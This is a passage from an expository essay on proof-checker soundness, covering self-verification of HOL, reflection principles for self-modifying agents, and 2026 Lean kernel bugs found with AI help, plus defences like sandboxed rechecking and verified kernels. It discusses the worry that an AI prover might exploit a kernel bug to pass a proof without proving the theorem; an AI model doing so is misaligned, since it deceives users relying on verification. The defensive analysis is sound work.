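This argument needs a collection big enough to hold the sets for all the types. HOL has a type called ind, and its axiom of infinity makes ind infinite. Users can then form the type of all sets of individuals, the type of all sets of those sets, and so on, each larger than the last. HOL cannot prove that any single collection has room for them all. If it could, it would prove its own consistency, contrary to Gödel's theorem. Harrison therefore proved two nearby results, an approach he credits to Rob Arthan:

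- HOL proves that HOL without the axiom of infinity is consistent. In this weaker logic ind may have just one member, which makes every type finite, so the whole numbers provide enough room.
- HOL with a new axiom proves that the whole of HOL is consistent. The axiom says that some collection is larger than the whole numbers, and that whenever a set is smaller than this collection, so is the set of all its subsets. Ordinary set theory proves that such a collection exists.

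The first result is useful because almost all the known implementation bugs in HOL provers involved renaming and led to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. A bug in HOL Light might still have made it accept a false proof of its own correctness. Harrison thought a bug that nobody had noticed elsewhere was unlikely to appear in this particular proof, and Isabelle could recheck the proof.

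The model left out the rules for definitions, where Saaltink and Jones had found an inconsistency in early HOL. It also treated OCaml programs as mathematical functions, so it could not reveal the loophole that lets a user alter text strings. Harrison called the work a proof of concept.

### Definitions and a working kernel

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, added the missing definitions. They used HOL4 to study HOL Light's rules. In their formalisation, every theorem belongs to a context, which lists the definitions and axioms introduced so far. A new definition is sound if every interpretation that fits the old context can be extended to fit the new one.

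To define a new type, a user chooses a property of objects in an existing type and proves that at least one object has it. One can then interpret the new type as the set of objects with that property, so the definition is sound. Kumar and colleagues also proved that Arthan's more general rule for defining constants is sound. They could not prove soundness for a command that adds arbitrary axioms, so they checked HOL Light's three standard axioms one by one.

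They also replaced Harrison's new axiom with an assumption. Their theorems begin "if this relation obeys the usual laws of set membership" and do not specify the relation or the type it applies to. Unlike an axiom, which affects everything a prover proves afterwards, the assumption affects only the theorems that state it.

For HOL without infinity, whole numbers can represent sets. A number n is a member of m if the digit for 2ⁿ is 1 when m is written in binary. For example, 5 is 101 in binary, so its members are 0 and 2. These sets are all finite, so the consistency theorem for full HOL also has to assume that an infinite set exists. HOL cannot prove that any relation meets both conditions.

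Gödel's theorem restricts proofs of consistency, but Kumar and colleagues point out that it doesn't forbid HOL from proving its own rules sound in the sense they use. Their soundness theorem concerns only interpretations that satisfy the axioms, so it would still hold if there were no such interpretations, and the axioms could then be inconsistent.

They then wrote a version of HOL Light's kernel as functions in HOL4, proved that it follows the rules, and translated it into CakeML with a tool that also proves the translation correct. The work also exposed several errors in an older formal description of ProofPower's logic. *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover* lists the project among the steps that led to Candle, whose soundness proof also depends on an assumption about sets.

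### From "provable" to the statement itself

By the soundness theorem, a provable formula is true in every suitable interpretation. To derive the formula itself from this, Fallenstein and Kumar had to build an interpretation in which formulas mean what they mean to the user.

They call the logic described inside HOL4 "inner HOL" and the logic HOL4 itself uses "outer HOL". Let ⌜S⌝ be the inner formula that corresponds to an outer statement S, and let μ be the type whose members serve as sets. Their method works as follows:

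1. A program reads S and builds ⌜S⌝. For example, it turns "Suc x", the successor of x, into a data structure that records the name "Suc" applied to a variable named "x".
2. For each type used in S, HOL picks a one-to-one match between the objects of that type and the members of some set in μ. Let copy(x) be the member of μ that matches x. Any match will do, except that truth values and functions have fixed copies. Each of the other copies carries a label for its type, so objects of different types never share one.
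3. The program goes through the user's definitions in order and interprets each inner constant as the copy of the outer one. The inner name "Suc" now stands for copy(Suc). This interpretation satisfies the inner definitions because the outer constants satisfy the outer definitions.
4. The program proves that the value of ⌜S⌝ is copy(S), starting with the smallest parts. If ⌜f⌝ has the value copy(f) and ⌜x⌝ has the value copy(x), then ⌜f(x)⌝ has the value copy(f(x)).
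5. It follows that ⌜S⌝ is true in this interpretation exactly when S holds.
6. By the soundness theorem, if inner HOL proves ⌜S⌝, then ⌜S⌝ is true in this interpretation, so S holds.

The result is a theorem of outer HOL:

If μ is large enough, then: if inner HOL proves ⌜S⌝, then S.

The program has about 1,800 lines of ML, none of them in HOL4's trusted base.

Steps 1 to 5 resemble Boyer and Moore's use of MEANING, since they concern the values of formulas and not their proofs. Step 6 is about proofs, so Löb's theorem is relevant to it. The method works for any S that doesn't mention μ, even a false one. If S is 0 = 1, the resulting theorem is that HOL is consistent if a large enough type exists. HOL cannot prove its own consistency without this condition, because by Löb's theorem it would then also prove 0 = 1.

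### How large the type has to be

Fallenstein and Kumar require μ to be larger than ind and to be what set theorists call strongly inaccessible. This means three things:

- μ is larger than the whole numbers.
- Whenever a set is smaller than μ, so is the set of all its subsets.
- Combining fewer than μ sets, each smaller than μ, never gives a set as large as μ.

The whole numbers fail only the first condition. They meet the others because a finite set has finitely many subsets, and combining finitely many finite sets gives a finite set.

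Harrison's axiom amounts to the first two conditions. The third makes the assumption much stronger, because a strongly inaccessible collection provides an interpretation of ZFC. If ZFC could prove that one exists, it would prove its own consistency.

A single use of the reflection principle doesn't need a strongly inaccessible type. Fallenstein and Kumar first proved the principle from set-theoretic assumptions that a smaller collection can satisfy, then showed that a strongly inaccessible type satisfies them too. They chose strong inaccessibility because set theorists know it well, which made them more confident that they had stated their own assumptions correctly. In the usual interpretation of HOL, however, no type meets even Harrison's weaker condition, so getting S without the "if" requires an axiom that adds a large type.

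### Using the principle repeatedly

Suppose an operating system must never overwrite a certain file, but can replace itself with a new version. If every version must keep the same replacement mechanism, the designers can verify that mechanism once, using the reflection principle only once. If updates can change the mechanism, later versions may need the principle too.

The simple version of the principle cannot be reused in this way. It needs a large type in outer HOL, but the proof in inner HOL may use only the ordinary axioms. If the inner proof is allowed to assume one large type, outer HOL has to assume two, one larger than the other. In general, n nested large types inside require n + 1 outside, so each reuse would leave one fewer to assume until none remained, as happened to the agent that started with T₇.

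Model polymorphism avoids this with proofs that work for an unspecified number t. It uses the same idea as the parametric polymorphism of tiling agents, but with large types in place of new axioms. Define Large(t) as follows:

- Large(0) says that μ is at least as large as ind.
- Large(t + 1) says that μ is strongly inaccessible and contains a smaller collection that satisfies Large(t).

So Large(3) asserts that there are three strongly inaccessible collections, one inside another. Now let Safe(t, v) mean that version v, along with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for t updates. Fallenstein and Kumar's program proves this principle in HOL4:

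If inner HOL proves "for every t, Large(t) ⇒ Safe(t, v)", then for every t, Large(t + 1) ⇒ Safe(t, v).

Let v₀ be the first version of the operating system. It installs an update v only if it has an inner proof of "for every t, Large(t) ⇒ Safe(t, v)". The designers can argue:

1. Safe(0, v₀) holds, because they have verified v₀ apart from its replacement mechanism.
2. Suppose Large(t + 1) holds and v₀ installs v. Then inner HOL proves "for every t, Large(t) ⇒ Safe(t, v)".
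3. By the principle, Safe(t, v) holds.
4. This is true of any v that v₀ might install, so Safe(t + 1, v₀) holds. One update leads to v, and v is safe for t more.
5. From lines 1 and 4, for every t, Large(t) ⇒ Safe(t, v₀).

Line 5 is the condition that successors of v₀ must meet, so the next version can keep the same mechanism, or use a different one that meets the same standard, without reducing the trust it can pass on. Each update uses up one large type but also leaves one fewer update to account for. The proof builds a slightly different interpretation, or model, for each t, which is roughly how the method got its name.

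Someone still has to believe the initial assumption. Ten updates require ten nested large types, and an unlimited number requires Large(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of collection, would provide this. Their definition seems to need only a strongly inaccessible collection with infinitely many smaller ones inside it, but ZFC cannot prove that such a collection exists either.

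### What the implementation showed

Fallenstein worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the safety of advanced AI. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), one purpose of the project was to find engineering difficulties that might not be apparent in a purely mathematical theory. The most important difficulty came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one constant apply to many types, so the program must interpret a constant such as "=" separately for each type at which S uses it.

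The reflection principle can produce theorems in practice, but nobody had used it to verify a self-replacing program. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016) quotes a reviewer who noticed this gap and said that HOL4 apparently had no program for checking inner proofs. To use the principle, one must first prove in HOL4 that inner HOL proves ⌜S⌝, and without such a program this may be harder than proving S directly. Soares, who also worked at MIRI, agreed with the reviewer's overview.

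Another reviewer suggested that repeatedly adding reflection axioms would be an easier way to allow any finite number of replacements. Soares replied that this helps "in a sense" but doesn't solve the underlying problem, since MIRI wanted to understand self-reference and had no plans to run such an agent. For someone who only needs a safe proof checker, the reviewer's suggestion seems good enough, and the simulation test is even simpler.

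*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes an attempt to build such an agent in Botworld, a simulated grid whose robots can inspect and reprogram one another. Like the earlier agent with a safe default action, it would follow an untrusted component's suggestions only when they came with proofs. Kumar and Fallenstein had only partly proved this design correct. The agent's proofs needed an internal copy of Botworld and many other definitions, and the reflection program's running time grew faster than the number of definitions. They estimated that finishing would take four more person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the tools it needed. *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019) reports Kumar's later view that the project was a massive undertaking but had built much of the necessary infrastructure.

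Fallenstein and Kumar also proposed an extensible version of HOL that would apply the soundness test where Milawa applies the simulation test. A new checker could then accept true statements that the old one could not prove, such as "HOL is consistent", which it might take as an axiom. The simulation test would reject this checker because HOL has no proof of that statement. A system that assumed a large enough type could prove the statement and approve the checker. The extra power would come entirely from the assumption, since HOL4 can already prove "if there is a large enough type, then HOL is consistent" and the new checker would only drop the condition.

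## Lean in 2026: AI provers and AI attackers against one kernel

Proof assistants became far more powerful in 2026 without needing new rules of inference. Language models wrote proofs for Lean, and Lean's kernel checked them as it would check a person's.

### Proofs by the million lines

Formalising a large theorem used to be slow work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the Kepler project at about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines of proof scripts. In autoformalisation, an AI system reads the paper and writes the formal proof. When the company Math Inc. tried this on the prime number theorem in September 2025, people still had to step in whenever the AI got stuck. Much larger projects followed:

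| Date | Subject | Lines | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Large parts of a topology textbook | 130,000 | 2 weeks |
| March 2026 | Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | 500,000 | – |
| September 2026 | Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 11 days |
| November 2026 | The Riemann hypothesis | 17 million | – |

All but the first of these are in Lean. Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, has 2.5 million lines and has been built by more than 700 people since 2017.

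Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalised a result that mathematicians had accepted since the 1990s. The Riemann hypothesis had no accepted proof until Levent Alpöge released one as a Lean library on 20 November. In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code, according to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers, none with Lean code, because of a sign error.

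Line counts exaggerate the amount of mathematics, because AI systems write long-winded proofs. Later editing cut the sphere-packing proof to about 200,000 lines. But nobody is going to read the Fermat proof in full, because it would take five months at one line per second without sleep.

Readers don't need to trust the models that wrote these proofs, just as they don't need to trust any other proof search, so a new model doesn't need a formal proof like the one Milawa required for each new checker. But confidence in a 13-million-line proof then depends almost entirely on the checker. The models that became good at writing proofs also became good at finding bugs in checkers.

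### Looking for proofs of False

Lean and Rocq both represent a contradiction as a statement called False. If a checker accepts one proof of False, an attacker can use that proof to get the checker to accept any statement. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model working under a researcher's guidance, found seven proofs of False in Rocq. It also found two in nanoda, an independent Lean checker written in Rust, but none in Lean's official kernel.

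Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in the official kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. The kernel should refuse any definition that contains a variable that was never introduced. It made this check for ordinary definitions and theorems, but not for "opaque" definitions, whose contents Lean keeps hidden. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit the gap, and that such a program already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

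Three days later, Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and otherwise multiply it by 3 and add 1. Starting from 3, for example, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Extensive testing has found no exception. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did a version of nanoda that was a week out of date.

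In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces this to two unrelated missing checks. The check missing from the official kernel concerned inductive types, which are defined by listing the ways to build their members, like Lean's whole numbers. In a nested inductive type, the type being defined appears inside another type, as when a tree consists of a label and a list of smaller trees. The kernel handles these by generating an auxiliary type, here a special-purpose "list of trees". If a type had a parameter that its building rules never mentioned, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, so the kernel never checked whether what the user had supplied for it made sense.

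nanoda did make that check. Its own mistake was in expressions that pick out one component of a structured object, where it didn't verify the name given for the object's type. One expression in the Collatz proof got past both checkers.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. Jeremy Chen had separately reported the nanoda bug, which had been fixed a week earlier. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but couldn't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report.

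Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to search the official kernel and found more mistakes. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists twelve changes to the kernel, including the two July fixes. Five fix soundness bugs and one fixes a possible soundness bug. The other six deal with harmless mistakes or add precautions. De Moura published a second postmortem on 24 August, about the hunt for kernel bugs.

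At least some of these bugs were probably already in the kernel in March, when Claude found nothing there. Finding no bugs is therefore weak evidence that a kernel is sound, especially when a stronger model may arrive within months.

Other faults were in the software underneath the kernel. The kirancodes.me post *who watches the watchers* describes a Claude agent that ran over 105 million automated tests on lean-zip, a compression program verified in Lean. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime that affected every version of Lean up to then. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* showed Lean's editor displaying check marks beside a nonsensical proof. The bug was in a function for cutting up strings, whose compiled code native_decide trusted.

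In all these searches, a person set out to find bugs. Some people worried that an AI system asked for a difficult proof might exploit a kernel bug on its own initiative, because that could be easier than proving the theorem. By December, Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, had not seen this happen, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. This is somewhat reassuring about today's systems, but it would be a poor basis for designing a checker, because a single successful exploit could look like an ordinary proof.

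### Rechecking in a sandbox

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, alongside code that deliberately tries to mislead. In everyday work, users can rely on the blue check marks the editor shows once the kernel has accepted a proof. The check marks are not enough against an attacker, because Lean's tactics are programs that can do anything on the user's computer, including interfering with the kernel.

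For proofs from an untrusted source, the manual recommends a tool called comparator:

1. The user writes the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted proof in a sandbox, which stops the code from affecting the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof as plain data.
4. Outside the sandbox, the official kernel, nanoda or both check the exported proof.
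5. Comparator confirms that the proved statement is the one in the trusted file.

The five soundness bugs in the August list give a rough test of this procedure. Three did not affect people who used comparator, even with the official kernel alone. The other two, including the Collatz bug, survived the export, so users also needed a second checker. For the Collatz bug, that checker had to be up to date, and the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) advised anyone dealing with malicious proofs to upgrade nanoda too.

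The sandbox then becomes part of the trusted base. The instructions on Reservoir, Lean's package index, include an extra safeguard against a known vulnerability in the sandboxing tool Comparator uses.

A second checker helps most when its bugs are unrelated to the first's. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one faulty proof in a thousand, independently and at random, both would accept only one in a million. Honest mistakes may behave roughly like this, but an attacker can look for a bug in each checker and write one proof that uses both. The Collatz proof exploited a bug in each checker, whether or not the model had seen the nanoda report. This was still harder than exploiting one checker, because both bugs had to be unfixed in the versions people were running.

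Copying another checker's design reduces the protection further. Carneiro's checker, lean4lean, is written in a different language from the official kernel, but it had the same Collatz bug because its treatment of inductive types follows the official code. nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote separately, did not have the bug. By December the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection for comparing checkers, had 36 entries, but any that started from the same design are not really independent.

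Lean's developers have since made rechecking easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) introduces `lake check`, a command that exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it runs four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche, and con-ron. The last two come with formal proofs about their own correctness. The command also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, whereas the ordinary version might silently give a wrong answer.

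### Should Lean restrict what its users can program?

A user could trigger the Collatz bug only through metaprogramming, which means writing a program that constructs definitions or proofs. Lean's front end, which translates what people type into the kernel's language, would have caught the faulty expression, but a metaprogram can send an expression directly to the kernel. In the July discussion, some people proposed removing or restricting metaprogramming.

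De Moura calls this "misguided". The front end is untrusted by design, so soundness can't depend on it to block bad expressions. An attacker could also bypass it by writing Lean's compiled proof files by hand or altering the computer's memory. The kernel therefore has to reject bad definitions itself, in its own process.

LCF relied on the same principle, which also explains why proof search could improve so quickly in 2026. If soundness had depended on restricting the search programs, each new AI prover would have needed its own safety review.

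However, the argument does not justify relying on the editor's check marks. In the editor, the kernel shares a process with whatever metaprograms the user has loaded, so it lacks the isolation de Moura requires. It gets that isolation only when a tool such as comparator exports the proof and checks it elsewhere.

### Is too much in the kernel?

*Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026) draws a different lesson from the Collatz bug. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for inductive types, including nested ones. In Isabelle and the HOL systems, programs outside the kernel construct these types from a few basic principles and prove their expected properties, so a mistake in the programs can't produce a contradiction. Paulson borrows Bertrand Russell's comparison of postulating what one wants to theft and deriving it to "honest toil", though he admits that the toil is gruelling. He also notes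 that several soundness bugs in Rocq came from the kernel's handling of recursive functions, another feature that Isabelle derives.

Paulson said he wasn't sure why dependent type theories could not do the same. Lean may be able to do most of this. Breitner has since written a tool that can construct every kind of inductive type Lean allows from five basic ones, with proofs that the expected equations hold. But these equations are theorems that somebody has to apply, while the kernel uses its built-in equations automatically whenever it computes, so proofs that depend on the conversion rule might become longer or slower. Breitner also thinks people have exaggerated the worries about the theory of nested types, and that the danger lay in the complicated bookkeeping needed to implement them.

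Paulson also complains that Lean, unlike an LCF system, keeps each proof after checking it, partly so that independent checkers can read it. He compares this to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find that it won't start when the first one breaks down. On 30 July he wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

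Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the bugs Selsam had found. This answers part of the complaint, because at least one of those bugs could have let a false proof through comparator if the user had run only the official kernel. But the bugs were discovered because Selsam looked for them, not because nanoda had rejected a proof in ordinary use.

Stored proofs also help against hostile code. A malicious program may bypass the type system that protects an LCF kernel, for example through HOL Light's loophole with text strings. Lean can export its proofs, so someone can do the final check on a machine that has never run the attacker's code. De Moura therefore has a good reason to keep the proofs, but Paulson has the stronger argument about what belongs in the kernel, because fewer built-in rules leave fewer places for a check to be missing.

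Lean's developers seem to accept at least part of the case for simplicity. Arthur Adjedj is carrying out a plan to renovate the kernel's logic, which would make checkers easier to write, and is also working on simpler kernels.

Proofs become harder to store as they grow. Kevin Buzzard, the number theorist behind the Xena Project, ran out of memory when he tried to compile the Fermat proof on his own computer. He succeeded only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Another Lean project, on the Courtade–Kumar theorem, has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. De Moura says the current way of running external checkers won't work at that size, and he wants more compact files and checkers that can process a project in parts. Until those exist, mainly people with very large computers will be able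 to check the largest proofs independently.

### Four questions to ask about a Lean proof

Buzzard proposed four questions for anyone who hears that Lean has checked an AI-generated proof:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement?
4. Is the proof valid?

A kernel addresses only the last of these. The Riemann proof shows how people can address the rest under good conditions. Mathlib already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the library, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof met all four criteria.

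*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, replayed all 175,187 modules through the official kernel. He confirmed that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms and that nobody had tampered with the copy of Mathlib. The independent kernel nanoda checked the full exported proof in under 28 minutes.

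Statements are not always so easy to check. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. It says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are whole numbers and n is at least 3. In Lean the whole numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. This mistake does little damage because nobody will be able to prove the statement, but a mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous.

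Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, made such a mistake on purpose. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number from 4 upwards is the sum of two primes. In Lean, subtracting a larger whole number from a smaller one gives 0, so 6 − 20 = 0. Karazoupis used this to write a version of the conjecture that requires the sum of two primes minus the target to be 0, instead of requiring the sum to equal the target. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even target from 6 upwards, including 20. An online version of comparator ran six kernels on the proof, and all of them accepted it. The proof was valid, but the statement it proved wasn't Goldbach's conjecture.

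A person who knows Lean could spot this in one short formula, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. According to Buzzard, its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked those for the exceptional groups. He considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right. It is evidence, because many mistakes in the list would make the theorem false and so impossible to prove, but it doesn't rule out a mistake that makes the theorem weaker.

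Of 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Buzzard found around 38 for which the code never states the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an open problem in algebra since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw that the paper came with Lean code might well have assumed it did.

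### The Navier–Stokes dispute

In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which carries a million-dollar prize, and published a paper and a Lean proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The problem is whether a flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite at some point, and OpenAI proved that it can. Two separate disputes followed, neither about the kernel.

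In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared the paper with the Lean code and found that the two prove different intermediate results. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the code needs m + 5 because it sums a different infinite series. A later bound on pressure differs in its formula and its proof.

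Bastounis and his colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong. They argue that the code cannot show that the paper's argument is correct. As an example, they gave a chatbot an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a translation into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². The chatbot returned a correct proof with the right factors, so Lean accepted it even though the original argument was wrong.

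This matters to mathematicians who want to learn the method from the paper or use one of its lemmas elsewhere, but not to somebody who only wants to know whether the theorem is true. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). This rules out a perfect general translator, but people can still compare a particular paper with its code, as the three of them did.

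The other argument was about whether OpenAI had solved the right problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's official description, written by Charles Fefferman in 2000, allows an external force to act on the fluid. OpenAI's proof uses a specially constructed force, so it does solve the problem as the institute stated it. Howlett, in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, reports that most experts had in mind a fluid with no external force, and that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without one. Luis Silvestre, a mathematician at the University of Chicago, considers the prize problem settled, "but the main problem for the Navier-Stokes equations is not".

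## Lean kernels proved consistent in Lean

Adding more checkers makes it less likely that a bad proof gets past all of them, but the Collatz proof still got past two. A proof that a checker has no bugs that let bad proofs through would be stronger evidence. Lean has had a kernel with such a proof since October 2026. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof.

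Verifying a kernel starts with writing down the type theory as exact rules, separately from any program. The rules then need a model, an interpretation in set theory under which they never lead to a falsehood. The last and longest step is to prove that the program accepts only what holds in the model. Davis and Myreen did all this for Milawa in HOL4, which has a stronger logic than Milawa, whereas the work on Lean is done in Lean itself.

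### Types as sets

The notation [e] means the set-theoretic object that an expression e stands for. A type stands for a set, and each expression of that type stands for a member of that set. So [4] is a member of [number], and [2 + 2] is the same object as [4]. Statements are types too. A true statement stands for a set with one member, and a false statement stands for the empty set.

A kernel fits this model if two things hold for every conclusion it reaches:

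- If it finds that e has type t, then [e] is a member of [t].
- If it finds that e and e′ compute to the same thing, then [e] = [e′].

Consistency follows because if the kernel accepted e as a proof of False, [e] would be a member of [False], which is empty. The Collatz bug violated the first condition because the kernel never checked the type of one of the expressions it was given.

Lean's types are arranged in universes. The type of numbers belongs to the first universe, which is itself a type in the second, and so on. Carneiro's set-theoretic model of Lean needs a strongly inaccessible cardinal for each universe after the first few, but any one proof uses only finitely many universes. *Lean's Type Theory* therefore shows that Lean is consistent if ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for every n. A much weaker assumption would not be enough, because Lean can itself build a model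 of ZFC with any given finite number of inaccessible cardinals.

Most mathematics needs far less. Rute (2024), a logician, noted on Lean's discussion forum that Mathlib never uses more than about four universe levels. Rute (2025) later asked there whether Lean and this set theory prove the same theorems about whole numbers. This doesn't follow from each being consistent if the other is, because the theory T described earlier is consistent if Peano arithmetic is, yet it proves a false statement about numbers. Rute sketched an argument that the answer is yes. Inside Lean, one can build a model of the set theory whose whole numbers match Lean's own, so whatever the set theory proves about them holds in Lean too.

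### lean4lean

Carneiro's independent checker, lean4lean, was the first attempt to connect a complete Lean 4 kernel to a formal account of its logic. Carneiro doubted that testing was a good way to find soundness bugs, because such bugs tend to occur where the developer never considered that anything could go wrong.

The formal account has six kinds of expression: variables, universes, named constants, functions, function types, and functions applied to arguments. A single relation covers both typing and computation:

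Γ ⊢ e ≡ e′ : α

It means that, given the variables listed in Γ, e and e′ are interchangeable expressions of type α. "e has type α" is the special case e ≡ e : α.

To prove the program correct, Carneiro needs a property called unique typing, which means that any two types of the same expression are interchangeable. The property matters because the kernel works out one type for each expression and relies on it from then on. *Lean's Type Theory* included a proof of unique typing, but Carneiro later reported an error in it. Typing and computation depend on each other, so the proof sorted them into numbered layers. It required that substituting an expression from layer 2 into one from layer 3 give a result in layer 3, but the result may be in layer 5. Unique typing became a conjecture again. The consistency of the logic was not in doubt, because there are other ways to construct the set-theoretic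 model, but the proof about the program needs some form of the conjecture.

By 2026 Carneiro had proved parts of the kernel correct. According to de Moura, in August the consistency proof still did not cover inductive types, which is where the Collatz bug was. De Moura argues that trying to finish the proof would have exposed the bug, which lean4lean shared. This is plausible, since the proof would have required showing that a certain expression had the right type, and nothing in the program established that.

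Because lean4lean copies the official kernel, it is a poor independent check on that kernel, but verifying it is more valuable, since a completed proof would also be evidence about the method the official kernel uses. In October de Moura expected the work to be finished within a few months. In early December Breitner mentioned rumours that the missing theory was done, but only by AI and not yet published.

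### From a verifying checker to con-leche

When the kernel bugs came to light in July, Breitner, who works for the organisation that develops Lean, did not want to wait. He began with a "verifying" checker, which would justify each step as it ran. This was less ambitious than a verified checker because it would have no general proof of correctness.

On 30 July he described the design to Claude, a modified version of nanoda with a small LCF-style kernel for set theory inside it. Whenever the checker found that e had type t, it also had to prove that [e] is a member of [t], and whenever it simplified e to e′, it had to prove that [e] = [e′]. After a few weeks this worked on a sizeable part of Mathlib, but it was too slow for practical use.

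Part of the overhead came from building long statements about sets and passing them around. The rest came from recovering information that the model doesn't keep. Suppose the checker has to simplify "the function that takes x to x + 1, applied to a". To justify the step in set theory, it must establish that [a] belongs to the function's domain. In type theory, this follows from the rules, because there is only one way for such an expression to have a type. But the checker might have only the fact that the value of the whole expression belongs to some set, which isn't enough to determine how the value was produced. It therefore had to work out the types again before simplifying, extra work that Breitner calls the "certification tax".

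con-leche pays for the proof once. Like Boyer and Moore's CANCEL, it comes with a general theorem about the program, so it has nothing extra to prove when it runs. Claude wrote it in Lean under what de Moura describes as heavy supervision by Breitner. The theorem concerns environments, which are the lists of definitions, axioms and theorems that a kernel has accepted so far. In words, it is:

If the set theory used for the model is consistent, then every environment that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory.

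The model follows Carneiro's. Under that assumption, con-leche never accepts a proof of False, because no model can contain one. This guarantee covers every programming mistake that could let a contradiction through, including mistakes nobody has thought of. It also addresses doubts about the logic itself, including those about nested inductive types, because a flaw in those rules would leave some accepted environment without a model.

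A kernel for which this theorem holds cannot accept arbitrary axioms, because a user could add False as an axiom, and the resulting environment would have no model. It also can't automatically accept the axioms that native_decide adds, because a compiler bug could make one false. A proof that depends on a native_decide axiom can't have con-leche's guarantee unless something else establishes the axiom.

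A kernel that rejected everything would also satisfy the theorem, so the evidence that con-leche is useful comes from running it. On all of Mathlib, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and takes about 100 seconds with eight threads. lean4lean and Milawa's verified runtime are slower than their conventional counterparts. People also used con-leche in November, when they were rushing to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

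### Why this doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem

con-leche's theorem is proved in Lean and concerns a checker for Lean's own logic. This is compatible with Gödel's second incompleteness theorem because the result depends on an assumption. Lean can prove that ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals is consistent for any particular n, but it cannot prove this for all n at once unless it is inconsistent. The assumption plays the same role as the large type in the work on HOL.

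One could drop the assumption by limiting the checker to, say, ten universes. Lean could then build the model using a few more, much as the T₇ agent could vouch for a T₆ agent. If Mathlib needs only about four levels, such a checker would handle nearly everything people do. But the gain would be small, because the proof would use the extra universes, and anyone who doubted the assumption would have the same reason to doubt the proof.

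con-leche's theorem is also weaker than the reflection principle that Fallenstein and Kumar implemented, which allows inferring S from "S is provable". The theorem rules out contradictions. That is enough to justify the inference when S has the form "every number passes this mechanical test", since even the theory T never proves a false statement of this form. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to such a statement.

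A set theory could be consistent and still prove a false statement of the form "there is a number that passes this test", as T does. Someone who believes that the set theory's axioms are true, and not merely consistent, doesn't have this worry.

### con-ron

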